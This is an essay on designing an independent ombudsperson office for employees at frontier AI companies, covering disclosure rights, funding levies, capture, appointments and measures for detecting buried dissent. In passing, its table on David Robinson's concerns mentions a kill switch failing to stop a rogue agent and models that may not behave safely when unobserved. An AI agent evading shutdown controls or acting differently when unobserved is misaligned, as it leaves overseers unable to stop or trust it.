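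The certificate would have more legal value in Europe than in the United States. The European Union's directive protects people who go public about a breach of the law if an authority took no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch recognize that international best practice protects such disclosures but don't recommend adding this protection to US law because it has no precedent there. An American engineer would have to rely on her company's promise, and the office should tell her so before giving her the certificate.

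### Answering the reporter and closing the case

On Wednesday the office should tell the engineer what it checked, what the company said, what the office concluded and whether the release will go ahead. A full answer helps her judge whether anyone took her seriously and lets her point out mistakes. It may also reveal secrets she didn't know, such as the result of the repeat test. The office can give her the conclusion without the score, as long as it tells her it is withholding something.

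The employee should get this answer even if she turns out to be wrong. AIWI tells insiders that they will receive feedback from the EU AI Office even if they lack definite proof. The directive also requires authorities to explain why they closed a case as clearly minor. It allows them to close repetitive reports that add nothing meaningful to a concluded case. An AI office should use that power sparingly, because a second employee who independently notices the same problem has added something meaningful.

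Closing a case as soon as the company promises to do better would make the office's figures look good without showing that the problem was fixed. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors recommend a period for repairs and then check whether the company has made them. If the engineer's company promises to test the final version from now on, the office could keep the case open until the next release, then check whether the fingerprints match or the company can explain the difference with data.

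The office then has to choose how much to publish. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of options, from publishing nothing, to stating only that a review took place, to publishing a summary or a detailed report. They warn that a bare statement could falsely reassure readers, who may assume the company passed. If the case began with one employee, even the date of the review could help her employer identify her. Ganz and Koch want authorities to publish anonymized figures on the number of cases, their outcomes and how long they took. The office could publish those every year. It could add a summary of the engineer's case after enough further releases that the lesson about testing final versions can no longer be traced to one meeting.

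## Keeping the office independent of those who pay for it

An office could follow this procedure and still go easy on the companies that fund it. Scholars call it capture when an office that should hold an industry to account comes to serve it instead. This can happen without bribery, since an ombudsperson who will soon have to ask a company for next year's budget may be more willing to accept a weak answer from its executives.

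### Who pays

The clearest warnings come from finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recounts how bundles of risky mortgages received the best ratings. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). An honest audit could therefore have lost Andersen the consulting fees as well as the audit fee. US law later restricted such consulting, but auditors still depended on their clients.

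Similar ties already exist in AI. Anthropic pays Accenture directly to evaluate it from inside, and the two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against evaluators having other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture may still do honest work, but an employee with a concern can't tell from outside. The ombudsperson's office should sell nothing to the companies, even though training courses or model tests would be easy income.

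An office inside a company is the most exposed to budget pressure because the executives it questions can influence its funding every year. Its best protection is a budget that the directors fix for several years at a time. A shared office should be funded by a levy, with each company's payment set by a formula rather than by the company itself. Kalkar and colleagues want a separate administrator, which no company helps govern, to collect the money for AI evaluations and assign the work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar fund.

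The levy should depend on a company's size, not on the number of concerns its staff raise. If companies paid per case, they would have a reason to discourage reports, and the office would have a reason to keep weak cases open.

A compulsory levy requires a law, and whoever sets the rate gains influence over the office. The US accounting oversight board collects a compulsory fee from public companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. Companies could lobby to lower the rate or keep it from rising.

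### A levy for ten staff

Suppose the office employs an ombudsperson and three technical specialists at $300,000 each, plus six lawyers, investigators and intake staff at $200,000 each. Their pay comes to $2.4 million a year. Taxes, premises, secure computers and retainers for outside experts add half that, or $1.2 million. Computing for one inquiry as large as the Hugging Face one adds $400,000, bringing the total to $4 million.

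Five companies share the cost according to size. The shares in this example are invented.

| Company | Share | Normal payment | Payment if A leaves and the others fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $1.60 million | None |
| B | 25% | $1.00 million | $1.67 million |
| C | 15% | $0.60 million | $1.00 million |
| D | 12% | $0.48 million | $0.80 million |
| E | 8% | $0.32 million | $0.53 million |

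If the scheme is voluntary, company A can leave after a finding it dislikes. The others must then pay two-thirds more, or the office must manage on $2.4 million. With that budget, the office could keep only six of its ten staff, even if it gave up the computing money and its other costs fell in proportion to its payroll. Company B, facing a larger bill, might leave too, and the remaining three normally pay only $1.4 million in total. Company A could also put pressure on the office without leaving, by mentioning during an open case that it is reviewing its membership.

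Under a compulsory levy, A still owes $1.6 million, and the administrator can sue A for it. A reserve equal to one year's budget would cover A's missing payments for two and a half years. Building that reserve over five years would add 20 percent to everyone's bill. If A stopped developing frontier models altogether, the law would require the others to pay the amounts in the last column.

Companies could provide part of this protection without a law by paying in advance. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' content. In the example, A would pay $9.6 million up front to cover six years and couldn't take it back during a dispute. But the office would still depend on the company for later funding, as the Oversight Board relies on Meta to top up the trust.

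The companies can afford the levy. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the bottom of their range, a company spending $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, more than twice the office's whole budget. But capital spending is a poor basis for the levy, because a company that rents its computing power may report little capital spending. A levy on revenue or on total spending on computing would be harder to avoid.

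A levy wouldn't make the office independent by the usual standards of auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other fields typically see a threat to independence when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees, but suggests that AI may need a higher limit. In the example, four of the five companies each pay more than 10 percent. With five payers, at least one must supply 20 percent or more, so the office needs a rule that stops the largest payer from withholding its share.

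### Who appoints and dismisses the ombudsperson

A secure budget does little to protect the office's independence if the chief executive can replace the ombudsperson. Internal offices are again the most exposed to this risk, followed by government offices whose head a minister can dismiss at will. The ombudsperson should serve a fixed, non-renewable term of about six years, because someone hoping for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

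During that term, only a serious cause should justify dismissal, such as leaking a reporter's name, misconduct or inability to do the job. A "loss of confidence" shouldn't count, since any executive who receives an unwelcome finding can claim it. Meta's Oversight Board has a useful safeguard that requires a separate group of trustees, who also serve fixed terms, to consent before anyone ends a board member's contract.

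Protecting the ombudsperson from removal means that someone honest but slow may hold the office for years. A published review halfway through the term would put some pressure on her without giving anyone the power to remove her.

The choice of ombudsperson therefore matters more, and no single group should make it. A panel of seven could include two members chosen by the companies, two elected by current and former employees, one from an AI safety institute, and two with experience of handling safety concerns in other industries. If an appointment needs five votes, the companies' two members can't impose or block a candidate on their own.

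Proposals differ on whether companies should have seats on governing bodies. Kalkar and colleagues exclude them from governing the fund, while *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts ideas from banking regulation, gives them seats on the board that oversees a government coordinator. Both approaches can be right, because companies are more likely to open their files to an ombudsperson they helped choose, but they don't need a say over her budget. A mixed panel will take longer to choose someone than a single official would, and it may settle on a candidate who draws no objections because she has never challenged anyone.

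### The next job

A security specialist who wants to return to a frontier company after three years may hesitate to embarrass it. This problem affects a shared office and a government institute most, since both would recruit from the industry and lose staff to it. An internal office has a similar problem when its staff hope for promotion.

The usual safeguard is to forbid staff from owning shares in the companies or working for them for a period after leaving. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding every expert who owns such shares could leave too few qualified people, so it would bar only lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit and require the others to disclose theirs. This matches the looser rule for the office's panel, but permanent staff would still have to give up their shares.

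A ban on later employment also makes recruiting harder, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, and compensating people fairly for it costs money. If one of the three specialists leaves each year and the office pays her half her salary during a two-year waiting period, then after two years the office will be paying two former specialists at a time. That would cost $300,000 a year, or 7.5 percent of the example budget. California law voids most contracts that restrict where people may work next, so a private office there would probably need a statute allowing the ban, or would have to keep departing staff on its payroll during the waiting period.

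Companies may welcome the part of this rule that keeps investigators from taking secrets to rivals. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators could do this, and one measure under discussion would stop people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The office also needs to stop an investigator from joining the company she has just investigated, though companies have less reason to want that restriction.

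Rotation can help where the ban doesn't apply. Charnock and colleagues suggest changing evaluators between successive reviews so they don't grow too close to the people they assess. But each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. An office with only one security specialist can't rotate her, but it could have a panel member reread a sample of her cases.

### Access as a source of pressure

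Even an office with guaranteed funding can suffer if a company can deny it access. A private shared office and institutes that test models by agreement are the most exposed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access to them or facing legal threats.

The best evidence comes from METR and Redwood, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. To their credit, they disclosed that they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings and said that, beyond OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But according to Reuters, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement about drafting and redactions. Even careful people with strong reputations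 feel this pressure, and an ombudsperson would feel it in every case.

A company can also reward cooperative evaluators with better terms. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, while it keeps the right to approve reports from new ones until they establish a working relationship. This gives new evaluators a reason to be agreeable at the start, though the caution is understandable when a company is showing outsiders its secrets. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic's own definition of an independent evaluator rules out operational as well as financial dependence. An office whose access the company can cut off would hardly meet that definition.

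Publishing refusals, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI, discourages the company from shutting the office out. Once a year, the office could list how many requests it made to each company, how many the company refused, and how long the company took to answer. It should count a request as refused after a fixed number of days, or companies will delay instead of refusing. Kalkar and colleagues also propose sending disputes over evaluators' access to an arbitrator whose decisions bind both sides. Binding arbitration would help the office more than publicity if companies agreed to it.

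Publishing a company's refusals can put the employees who reported concerns at risk. If the office handles only two cases at a company in a year, managers may be able to work out which one led to a refused request for internal messages. The office may therefore have to leave out the most informative details. Publication may also damage its relations with a company that had a good reason to refuse, so the list should include the company's explanation.

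### The belief that the company must stay ahead

An ombudsperson can be captured without being pressured. They may sincerely believe that a careful company has to stay ahead of careless ones, so a two-week delay for another safety test carries its own safety risk. The argument has some merit, since a rival with weaker safeguards could gain from the delay. But any company that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can use it against every delay, so an office that accepts it will never find that a launch came too early.

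Internal offices are the most exposed because their staff hear the argument from colleagues they respect. A government that hosts an office may believe a national version of the argument, in which the rival is a foreign country.

The office can guard against this by keeping competition out of its findings. It would say whether the evidence supports the company's claim about the risk, and the directors would decide whether the race justifies taking that risk. If they decide it does, their signed reply should say so. Directors may, however, dismiss findings that omit the consideration they care about most. The mixed panel can also help by choosing at least one senior person from outside AI, who is less likely to share the belief but will take longer to understand technical claims.

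### A government that buries or exploits concerns

A government host depends less on companies' money, but it can have political reasons to ignore or misuse a concern. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and was unwilling to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. An official in such an administration might leave an awkward report unread. A government's priorities can also change after employees have reported concerns. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* cites the conversion of the US AI safety institute into CAISI as evidence that a government's goals won't always align with safety.

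The same paper describes the opposite danger, that a powerful coordinator could use safety reports to monitor what companies can build, force them to cooperate with intelligence services, or punish those that fall out of favour. Wiblin, a committed campaigner, expects officials hostile to Anthropic to demand political concessions from the company.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes several remedies that would suit a government office:

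- The law limits reports to safety purposes and penalizes officials who use them for anything else.
- The office collects only the data it needs.
- Companies can challenge its major decisions in court.
- Its powers expire unless the legislature renews them.

Each remedy has drawbacks. Strictly limiting the purposes for which reports can be used might keep prosecutors from using one that reveals fraud. Court challenges take too long for urgent cases. An expiry date protects people from an office that has turned hostile, but companies would also know exactly when to lobby for its closure, and a divided legislature could let a good office lapse by doing nothing.

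The better safeguards against the office staying silent are a term that outlasts the government that made the appointment, panel members chosen by more than one party, and yearly figures on how many concerns of each type the office left unanswered.

A private office should also plan for the possibility that a government later takes it over. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that a less benign compulsory regime may inherit a reporting system built voluntarily. The office's founding rules could require it to delete reporters' names and contact details before any transfer, but the new host could then ask reporters about unfinished cases only if they got in touch again.

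### Donors and campaigners

A charity that companies don't fund relies on donors, who have the most influence in its first years. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that AI assessment organizations generally rely on both philanthropy and company payments, and Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy unpredictable. A donor who expects AI to cause a global catastrophe may pay only for work on that risk. Another, who thinks such fears distract from present harms, may want the office to concentrate on discrimination or surveillance. In either case, an employee with a different concern could wait longer because of a grant condition she doesn't know about.

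Kalkar and colleagues argue that current plans for outside evaluators focus too narrowly on catastrophic risk. They work for organizations that would benefit from a broader market for evaluation, so they aren't neutral either. But their remedy doesn't depend on who is right, because lawmakers would set the criteria for which risks need evaluation and evaluators would apply them consistently. An ombudsperson set up without a statute could have the mixed panel adopt and publish the criteria for urgent cases, and could refuse any grant that would require changing them.

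The ombudsperson also has to stay out of campaigns. Wiblin wants more staff to object loudly, more journalists to investigate and more advocates to draw attention to companies' misconduct. That work may do a great deal of good, but if the office joined in, executives could easily dismiss its findings as campaigning. An engineer who found a serious security hole but thinks talk of catastrophe is exaggerated might also be reluctant to report it to the office.

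The office and its staff should take no position on bills, proposed pauses in AI development, or petitions. This rule should apply only from the day they start work, because barring everyone who had signed the petition for slower development would exclude many of the people most willing to take the job. The rule would still prevent some well-informed people from taking positions on the subject they know best.

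Funding from several sources can reduce any one donor's influence. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, and its research and review committees work independently of both. An AI office could refuse to take more than 20 percent of its budget from one donor. With a budget of $4 million, it would need at least five donors, each giving no more than $800,000 and having no say in which cases it takes. If only one donor is willing to start the office, the founders could exempt that donor from the limit for two years, publish the grant agreement, and give the donor no seat on the appointing panel.

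## Checking that the office does not bury dissent

An office with secure funding could still bury concerns. An office contains dissent when it takes in employees' concerns but those concerns neither change decisions nor reach anyone who could act. An ombudsperson can contain a great deal of dissent even if she acts in good faith, listens well, keeps every confidence and closes cases politely.

The office might treat the invented engineer's concern, that her company had tested a five-week-old version of its next model, as a quarrel with the manager who dismissed her objection. He might apologize and promise to listen in future, and she might feel better, but the company would release the model without repeating the test. Or the office might investigate properly but reply only after the release. If she hadn't been waiting for that reply, she would have gone to a regulator in the first week.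 In either case, the company could tell journalists that its staff have an independent ombudsperson, much as OpenAI answered the 2024 letter by pointing to its hotline.

A confidential channel can also keep employees from learning that colleagues share their concerns. If ten people confided the same worry to an ombudsperson, each might believe they were alone. By contrast, hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* in July, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026), and worried staff could see from the number of signatures that others agreed with them.

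### Ten complaint handlers

The classic evidence is *Internal Dispute Resolution* (Edelman, Erlanger and Lande, 1993), an interview study of people who handle discrimination complaints for employers. These handlers tended to see civil rights law as a loose standard of fairness that matched good management, and to recast discrimination claims as ordinary management problems. The researchers thought this might extend the law's reach, but might also weaken employees' rights by playing discrimination down.

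Their earlier working paper, *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints* (1991), describes the study's design. They interviewed complaint handlers at ten large employers in two midwestern counties, including a bank, two hospitals, a college and a bottling company. Each handler had dealt with at least five complaints for their current employer. The interviews were open-ended and lasted about two hours.

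Nine of the ten complaint handlers said avoiding lawsuits was a major reason for having an internal procedure, and all ten said paying attention to discrimination was good management. The law played only a minor direct part in how they judged complaints. Edelman and colleagues warn that an internal procedure can solve one person's problem without stopping the discrimination, for example by moving the complainant to another department.

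They also draw on Edelman's argument that organizations adopt visible structures to show respect for a law, whether or not the structures achieve much. This is most likely when the law is vague about compliance, stresses procedure over results and has weak enforcement. California's SB 53 has some of these features, and a company could send every monthly update it requires without ever changing a decision.

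The study is small, the sample wasn't random, and the handlers were describing their own work. The people who had complained weren't interviewed, so the study is better evidence of how handlers think than of how often discrimination continued. The handlers also worked for the employers, unlike an independent ombudsperson. But an independent ombudsperson would still be tempted to count a case as a success when the complainant is satisfied. That measure is worse for AI than for discrimination, because moving a woman away from a manager who discriminated against her at least protects her from him, while a model is just as dangerous after the engineer who complained about it moves to a better team.

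The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organization can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. In his account, loyalty makes them more willing to stay and complain, and the possibility of their leaving gives managers a reason to listen. An ombudsperson's office strengthens voice if complaints lead to changes. If they don't, the office may persuade critics to stay where they have little effect, and the public loses the warning that a resignation gives.

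Hirschman also discussed US officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to treat them as in-house critics, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. An ombudsperson who objected to every launch could end up in the same position.

### What a quiet channel can do

The first defence of such an office is that most of the concerns it might bury would never have become public anyway, if AI employees are like people with discrimination grievances. Edelman and colleagues cite a 1977 survey in which only 29 percent of people with a job discrimination problem did anything about it, and only 15 percent of those, or about 4 percent of the total, used an outside body. In another survey they cite, 29 percent of people with a discrimination grievance made a claim, compared with 80 to 95 percent of those with seven other kinds of grievance. Interviews with people who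 had stayed silent found that they feared retaliation, didn't want to feel like victims, or expected nothing to change.

Informal advice may bring some of these people forward. Five of the ten employers in the study offered counselling to staff who wanted to talk without committing themselves, and several promised to do nothing further unless the employee asked. Handlers who offered this believed it brought more people in. Four employers required a signed complaint before they would investigate, and several handlers said that employees were afraid to sign one.

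An informal process can also help someone who has no legal claim. Edelman and colleagues report that plaintiffs won only 21 percent of job discrimination cases in federal district courts between 1978 and 1985. A handler could fix a problem even if a court would have dismissed the case for lack of proof. Many AI employees are in a similar position, because they may be worried about conduct that is dangerous but legal.

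Mary Rowe, who spent about four decades as an ombudsperson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the fullest case for this way of working. She argued that people with a concern want a choice, and that a single compulsory procedure drives many of them away. An ombudsperson can help someone write to the person responsible, pass on a message on their behalf, or explain how to make a formal complaint. Rowe also recommended generic remedies, such as training for a whole department, which can stop a bad practice without singling anyone out.

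This approach would suit many safety problems at an AI company. If a team forgot to repeat a test after further training, a reminder to every team might fix this in an afternoon, and nobody would need to defend the mistake. Early advice would also spare colleagues an inquiry when the employee has misunderstood something or, like Nathan Labenz, has partly outdated information.

The approach fits less well when outsiders bear the risk. Rowe would generally let the person who raised a concern decide what to do about it, which makes sense if she is the one harmed. But if an AI employee chooses to drop the matter, the public remains exposed to a danger it doesn't know about. To respect the employee's choice and protect the public, the office can keep requests for advice private and under her control. Once she puts a safety concern on record, though, the office should judge the result by whether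 someone has dealt with the danger, even if she is already satisfied.

### The health service's guardians

England's National Health Service has tried an intermediary on a far larger scale. Its Freedom to Speak Up Guardians grew out of a 2015 review, led by the lawyer Robert Francis, of how the service treated staff who raised concerns. There are more than 1,300 guardians, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). They make sure that people who speak up are heard, thanked, supported and told the result, and they help secure a timely response, according to that office's *Annual Report 2026* (2026).

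Workers use the guardians heavily. They brought 7,087 cases in the year to March 2018 and 38,158 in the year to March 2025, more than five times as many. The number then fell about 1 percent to 37,770, according to *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (National Guardian's Office, 2026).

It is less clear whether speaking up changed much. According to the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025), which covers the record year, workers still viewed the guardians positively but were losing confidence that organizations would address concerns. The most common theme was inappropriate attitudes and behaviour. In the office's final annual report, a minister wrote that the service-wide NHS Staff Survey results showed a need for further action.

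Rising use and falling confidence are what one would expect if the guardians were taking in concerns that managers then ignored. But worse conditions in hospitals could also increase both complaints and pessimism, and a well-known guardian could lead staff to expect more than managers can deliver. Case numbers can't settle the question because they measure how many people spoke up, not whether wards became safer.

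Feedback from people who used the service doesn't show whether dissent is being buried either. The National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up data* reports that 80 percent of those who gave feedback would speak up again. But there were only 9,369 pieces of feedback, well under half the number of cases in any year since 2022, and people who had given up may not have replied. People can also be glad they spoke to a kind guardian even if the danger they reported continues.

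The National Guardian's Office, which supports the network and collects its figures, was preparing to close in May 2026 on the recommendation of a review by Penny Dash, according to its *Annual Report 2025/26 laid before Parliament* (2026). Its responsibilities were moving to the organizations that provide care, while NHS England would do related work and the Care Quality Commission, which regulates care, would provide oversight. The local guardians can continue, but without the separate national body that reported on them to Parliament. If nobody else publishes comparable figures, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the guardians are helping.

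An AI office faces the same risk on a smaller scale. It could publish rising case numbers and grateful comments for years while companies kept releasing models over their employees' objections. It should therefore report what happened with each danger employees raised, and someone who doesn't run the office should check those reports.

### Who decides that a process is adequate

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepts in principle 4 that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. A bad office could therefore leave employees worse off than no office, and the company would benefit from calling the office adequate on the first day.

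The letter does not say who decides whether the process is adequate, so someone other than the company, the employee or the ombudsperson has to. A regulator could decide in Europe, but the United States has no regulator with clear responsibility for frontier AI. A practical alternative is a yearly certificate that both an outside auditor and representatives elected by employees must approve. They would check that reports reach the board, a regulator and the independent office, that the anonymity works, and that most concerns about a release were answered before the release. If the certificate lapsed, the process would count as inadequate, which gives the company a reason to keep the process working. The representatives might withhold approval to gain something else, but the company would then only return to its position before the office opened.

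A certificate can't cover every case. For example, a process that takes a week is too slow for a danger two days away, even if it handled last year's concerns well.

The word "initially" also matters. The signers agreed to try the process first, but not to stop there if it failed. They didn't define failure, so a company could argue that any process still under way had not yet failed. The office and the companies should agree in advance that an employee may go public with confidential information in any of these situations:

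- The deadline that the office set at first contact passes without a reply that answers the concern.
- Serious harm is likely before the process can finish.
- The people who must decide are hiding evidence or punishing the reporter.
- The directors knowingly accept a serious risk to the public, and no public authority examines their reasons in time.

Companies would resist the last condition most, arguing that a process has worked if the directors read the evidence and gave their reasons. That is fair when the company bears the risk. But in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, the risk falls on people who depend on the power grid, and they never asked the directors to accept it for them.

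American authorities rarely examine such decisions, so employees in the United States could often claim that this condition applied, and Joshua Achiam's objection about a "carte blanche" to disclose would apply again. The best answer is to limit what employees may publish. They could reveal that the danger exists, what the directors decided, and enough evidence to make the claim credible, but never model weights, a working attack or instructions for making a pathogen. An employee who reasonably but wrongly believed that a condition applied should keep her protection, or few people would risk disclosing anything.

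The duty to use the process first should cover only confidential information. The signers wrote that "concerns" should go through it, and a company could interpret that word to include an employee saying publicly that the industry is moving too fast. Principle 3 conflicts with that reading, because it lets staff take concerns straight to the public if they protect trade secrets.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers exposed another gap in the letter's wording. Principle 4 protects people who share confidential information publicly after other processes fail, and principle 3 protects people who speak to an independent organization without revealing trade secrets. Neither clearly protects someone who tells a secret to one trusted outside expert, so the letter, read literally, gives more protection to an employee who tells the public. OpenAI reportedly suspected the three researchers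 of sharing a secret with an outside expert, which they deny.

The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI's promise that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns wouldn't reassure those colleagues much, because a company can welcome a concern and still punish someone for how they shared it. A promise to protect people who report concerns therefore has to specify which channels they may use.

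### What an office could have done about David Robinson's concerns

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen reports on 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*.

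Robinson complained that OpenAI's culture was to move from launch to launch without enough care and to rely on fixing problems after they appeared. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Robinson told NPR's Scott Simon that AI needs the kind of backups an airport has, so that a tired mechanic who ticks the wrong box doesn't cause a disaster (WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026)).

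OpenAI denied being reckless and said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring of models during training, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*.

An office that only passed information upwards would have added little in Robinson's case, because OpenAI's leaders, like everyone else, could read his reports. He told the podcaster Ezra Klein that the company kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while continuing to train and deploy them, Infobae reports. He had thought he should stay and fight for a change, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*.

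An office with a right to an answer might have helped with parts of his complaint:

| Robinson's concern | What the office could have done | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| A "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent | Checked the cause, then tested the repair | Other safeguards that nobody had tested |
| Too few people with experience in other dangerous industries | Asked the directors for a hiring plan with a date | Whether managers would listen to the new staff |
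| Launches came too fast for careful work | Compared testing times across launches and companies, and interviewed the teams | The company's wish to stay ahead |
| Nobody knows how to make very capable models choose safely when unobserved | Made the directors say in writing why they were continuing | The scientific problem |

Splitting the complaint up this way makes it easier to answer but could also limit its effect. The office might close the first two items, mark the third as improving, and report a success rate of 75 percent, while the culture that worried Robinson stayed the same. The complaint handlers studied by Edelman and colleagues did something similar when they turned claims about discrimination into management problems. The office should keep a general concern open alongside the specific ones and have the directors answer it too.

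Confidential handling would also have kept useful information from the public. Achiam replied to Robinson's essay, calling it substantive and agreeing that safety engineering from other fields wasn't well enough established in AI. Outsiders could learn from this that the worry was not limited to people who had left. A private report might have reached the directors several launches earlier, but readers would not have known about it.

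The office could offer every departing employee a confidential interview and ask which concerns they had raised and how those concerns were handled. It shouldn't measure its success by whether people like Robinson stay. According to Infobae, OpenAI lost at least 14 senior people in 2026, including managers responsible for safety, ethics and products. People leave for many reasons, but if five of them said the same warning had been ignored, the office would have good grounds for an inquiry.

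### Warning signs

Outsiders can't read the office's files, but the office could publish enough for them to notice when it is burying concerns. Each of the following signs could have an innocent explanation, so no single sign proves that the office is burying concerns.

| Warning sign | What to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns close after the release they were about | The share that received an answer before the release | Employees came forward only a day or two beforehand |
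| Safety concerns turn into personnel matters | How reporters described their concerns, and how the office classed them at the end | Some really were about a bad manager |
| Cases close on a promise | The share of repairs that the office tested itself | The next release hasn't happened yet |
| Nothing ever reaches the directors or a regulator | The yearly number of escalations | Managers fixed everything promptly |
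| More people use the office but fewer expect it to help | A survey of all staff, run by someone else | Unrelated events lowered morale |
| Former employees publicly repeat concerns that the office closed | An auditor's comparison of their statements with the files | The evidence didn't support them |
| The company mentions the office whenever critics ask about a danger | Press statements and testimony | The office really did examine that danger |

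The first sign is the most useful and the easiest to hide with averages. If one office answers in 12 days but receives concerns 10 days before a release, and another takes 20 days but receives them 30 days before, only the second answers in time, even though its average is worse. The office should therefore publish how many answers came before the release, along with how long they took.

The share of anonymous reports is a poor measure by itself. For reports to the health service's guardians, it fell from 17.7 percent in 2017 to 10.4 percent in 2021/22, according to Patient Safety Learning's *National Guardian's Office annual speaking up data summary 2021/22* (2022). Staff may have come to trust the guardians with their names, or the most frightened people may have stopped reporting. A survey that includes people who have never used the service could help distinguish between these explanations.

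With only ten serious cases a year, one late answer would change the rate by ten percentage points, so the office could publish three-year totals and let an outside auditor read a random sample of closed files every year. The auditor should also contact some reporters through their anonymous mailboxes, because the office may not have recorded what they thought of the outcome.

### Keeping other routes open

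An office can bury a concern completely only if the employee can't take it anywhere else. Her contract and the office's founding rules should therefore guarantee the following:

- She may talk to a lawyer, a regulator or a legislator at any time, whether or not she has used the office.
- The office tells her about those routes in writing at first contact, including which laws would protect her.
- Its deadline runs from her first report, and only she can agree to extend it.
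- She can withdraw from the office's process whenever she likes and take a dated copy of her own report with her, without any hazardous details.
- No settlement can require her to stay silent about a danger.
- The company can't discipline her for going to a regulator first, or use the office's existence as evidence that she had no need to.
- If several people have raised the same concern, the office tells each of them so, as long as this doesn't reveal who the others are.

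The ombudsperson needs protection for giving this advice. Edelman and colleagues mention mediators at a state agency who lost their jobs for telling people on the other side about their legal rights. A company could similarly complain that an ombudsperson was sending its staff to the regulator, so her contract should make such referrals part of her job.

Leaving employees free to take concerns outside the office has drawbacks. An employee may go to a regulator the day before the office would have fixed the problem, and two inquiries into the same test may interfere with each other. Some companies may also refuse to open their files to an office that helps people go elsewhere. The office can reduce these problems by asking the employee, without pressure, whether it may coordinate with the regulator. If she says no, it should continue its own inquiry and accept some duplication.
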